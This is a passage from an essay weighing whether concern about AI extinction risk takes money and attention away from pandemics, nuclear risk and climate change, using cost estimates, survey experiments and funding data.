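The weak point is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't show how much any single measure would contribute. If their estimate of the risk is right, the measures need to remove only about a twentieth of it. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% a decade would have to believe that the same measures would remove half of it.

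Part of the case still holds despite that objection. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast about engineered germs, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century.

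Their budget also shows that the probability of a risk is a poor guide to the cost of reducing it. The itemised measures come to about $320 billion, and about 94% of that is for biological risks. AI gets up to $10 billion, or about 3%, although it accounts for more than half of the risk in the estimates they use. Vaccines, protective equipment and a national system for monitoring wastewater are expensive. AI safety research mostly needs people and computers, and in 2024 there were few researchers to fund.

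If that budget is about right, $1 billion a year would have been enough for AI, and private donors should exceed it in 2026. The biological measures would cost about $30 billion a year, which no foundation could pay. By this reasoning, work on pandemics is shorter of money, even if AI is the larger danger. But the AI figure is a brief guess in a footnote, and Coefficient Giving reports that it still has more good projects than its staff can assess. Shulman and Thornley don't rank the hazards against each other, but they conclude that the United States spends too little on all three.

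### Does worry run out?

People who think AI gets too much attention often assume that it takes attention away from other dangers. The psychologist Elke Weber and others have proposed that this might happen because people can only worry so much, so when one danger frightens them more, others frighten them less. This theory is known as the finite pool of worry. Concern about climate change fell in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, which fits the theory, though Republican politicians were also turning against climate policy at the time.

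COVID-19 was a much better test because it frightened nearly everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues compared British surveys from April 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had hardly moved. Similarly, in YouGov's British polls, neither COVID-19 nor the invasion of Ukraine noticeably lowered the share who saw climate change as a likely cause of extinction.

Later work by Matthew Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention. People posted less about the climate on social media as they posted more about COVID-19, but those who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate. This makes sense because people can worry about several dangers at once, even if they have time to read about only a few. AI could therefore reduce news coverage of pandemics without making people less afraid of them.

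### Headlines about the end of the world

Many critics believe that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the idea with 10,800 participants. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each participant joined one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control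 group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would not vary between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction did make people take that danger more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase on a ten-point scale could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

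Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because bad news about AI makes all of its dangers seem more real. In the third experiment, the increase was smaller and statistically uncertain.

One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. After the same correction for multiple tests, this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. A distraction effect is still possible on this measure, but the better evidence is against it.

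Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Extinction would be worse than biased software, so some participants probably didn't use the top of the scale literally, or couldn't take the question seriously.

The experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, and months of heavy coverage might have a different effect. Both kinds of danger in the study came from AI, so the results don't show whether fear of AI reduces fear of pandemics or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other social problems, but their main article doesn't report the results.

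### Rivalry between institutions

Money and time are more limited than people's capacity to worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open whether existential risk crowds out other subjects in funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review suggests that human-like descriptions of AI might contribute to this by making speculative dangers vivid, but adds that nobody has yet established it.

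Coefficient Giving's spending on AI grew 2.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, and its spending on biosecurity 2.2-fold. This is limited evidence against crowding out, because biosecurity spending should have grown more slowly or shrunk if AI were taking money from it. But the funder's total budget was growing quickly, and it might have given even more to biosecurity if AI had seemed less urgent. Crowding out would be easier to detect in a fund with a fixed budget.

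The shortage of money for nuclear risk is partly older than the interest in AI that is sometimes blamed for it. The MacArthur Foundation, once one of the field's main supporters, decided to leave in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a popular cause. Longview Philanthropy, which moves large sums to AI safety, also runs a fund for nuclear policy. Staff may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving names its grantmakers' time as the main limit on its work, so the time they spend assessing an AI laboratory is not available for a vaccine project.

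### When one danger feeds another

The risks from AI and engineered pandemics also overlap. Coefficient Giving asked for new biosecurity proposals in 2026 partly out of concern that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. So alarm about AI brought money to biosecurity that might not otherwise have come.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of how much language models could raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several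 abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

If those yearly risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second. These are judgements about an event with almost no precedent, and 100,000 deaths is far below a global catastrophe. Still, by the experts' estimates, four fifths of the risk in the second case would come from AI.

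This overlap makes the spending ratio less certain because it affects the money as well as the risks. The early-2024 estimate of biosecurity philanthropy found only about $1 million to $10 million a year for work explicitly on AI and biology, and suggested that donors recorded more of it as AI safety. Some of the most useful safeguards work whether a risk is labelled AI or biosecurity. For example, a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse to make a dangerous virus whether the customer learned how to use it from a chatbot or a textbook.
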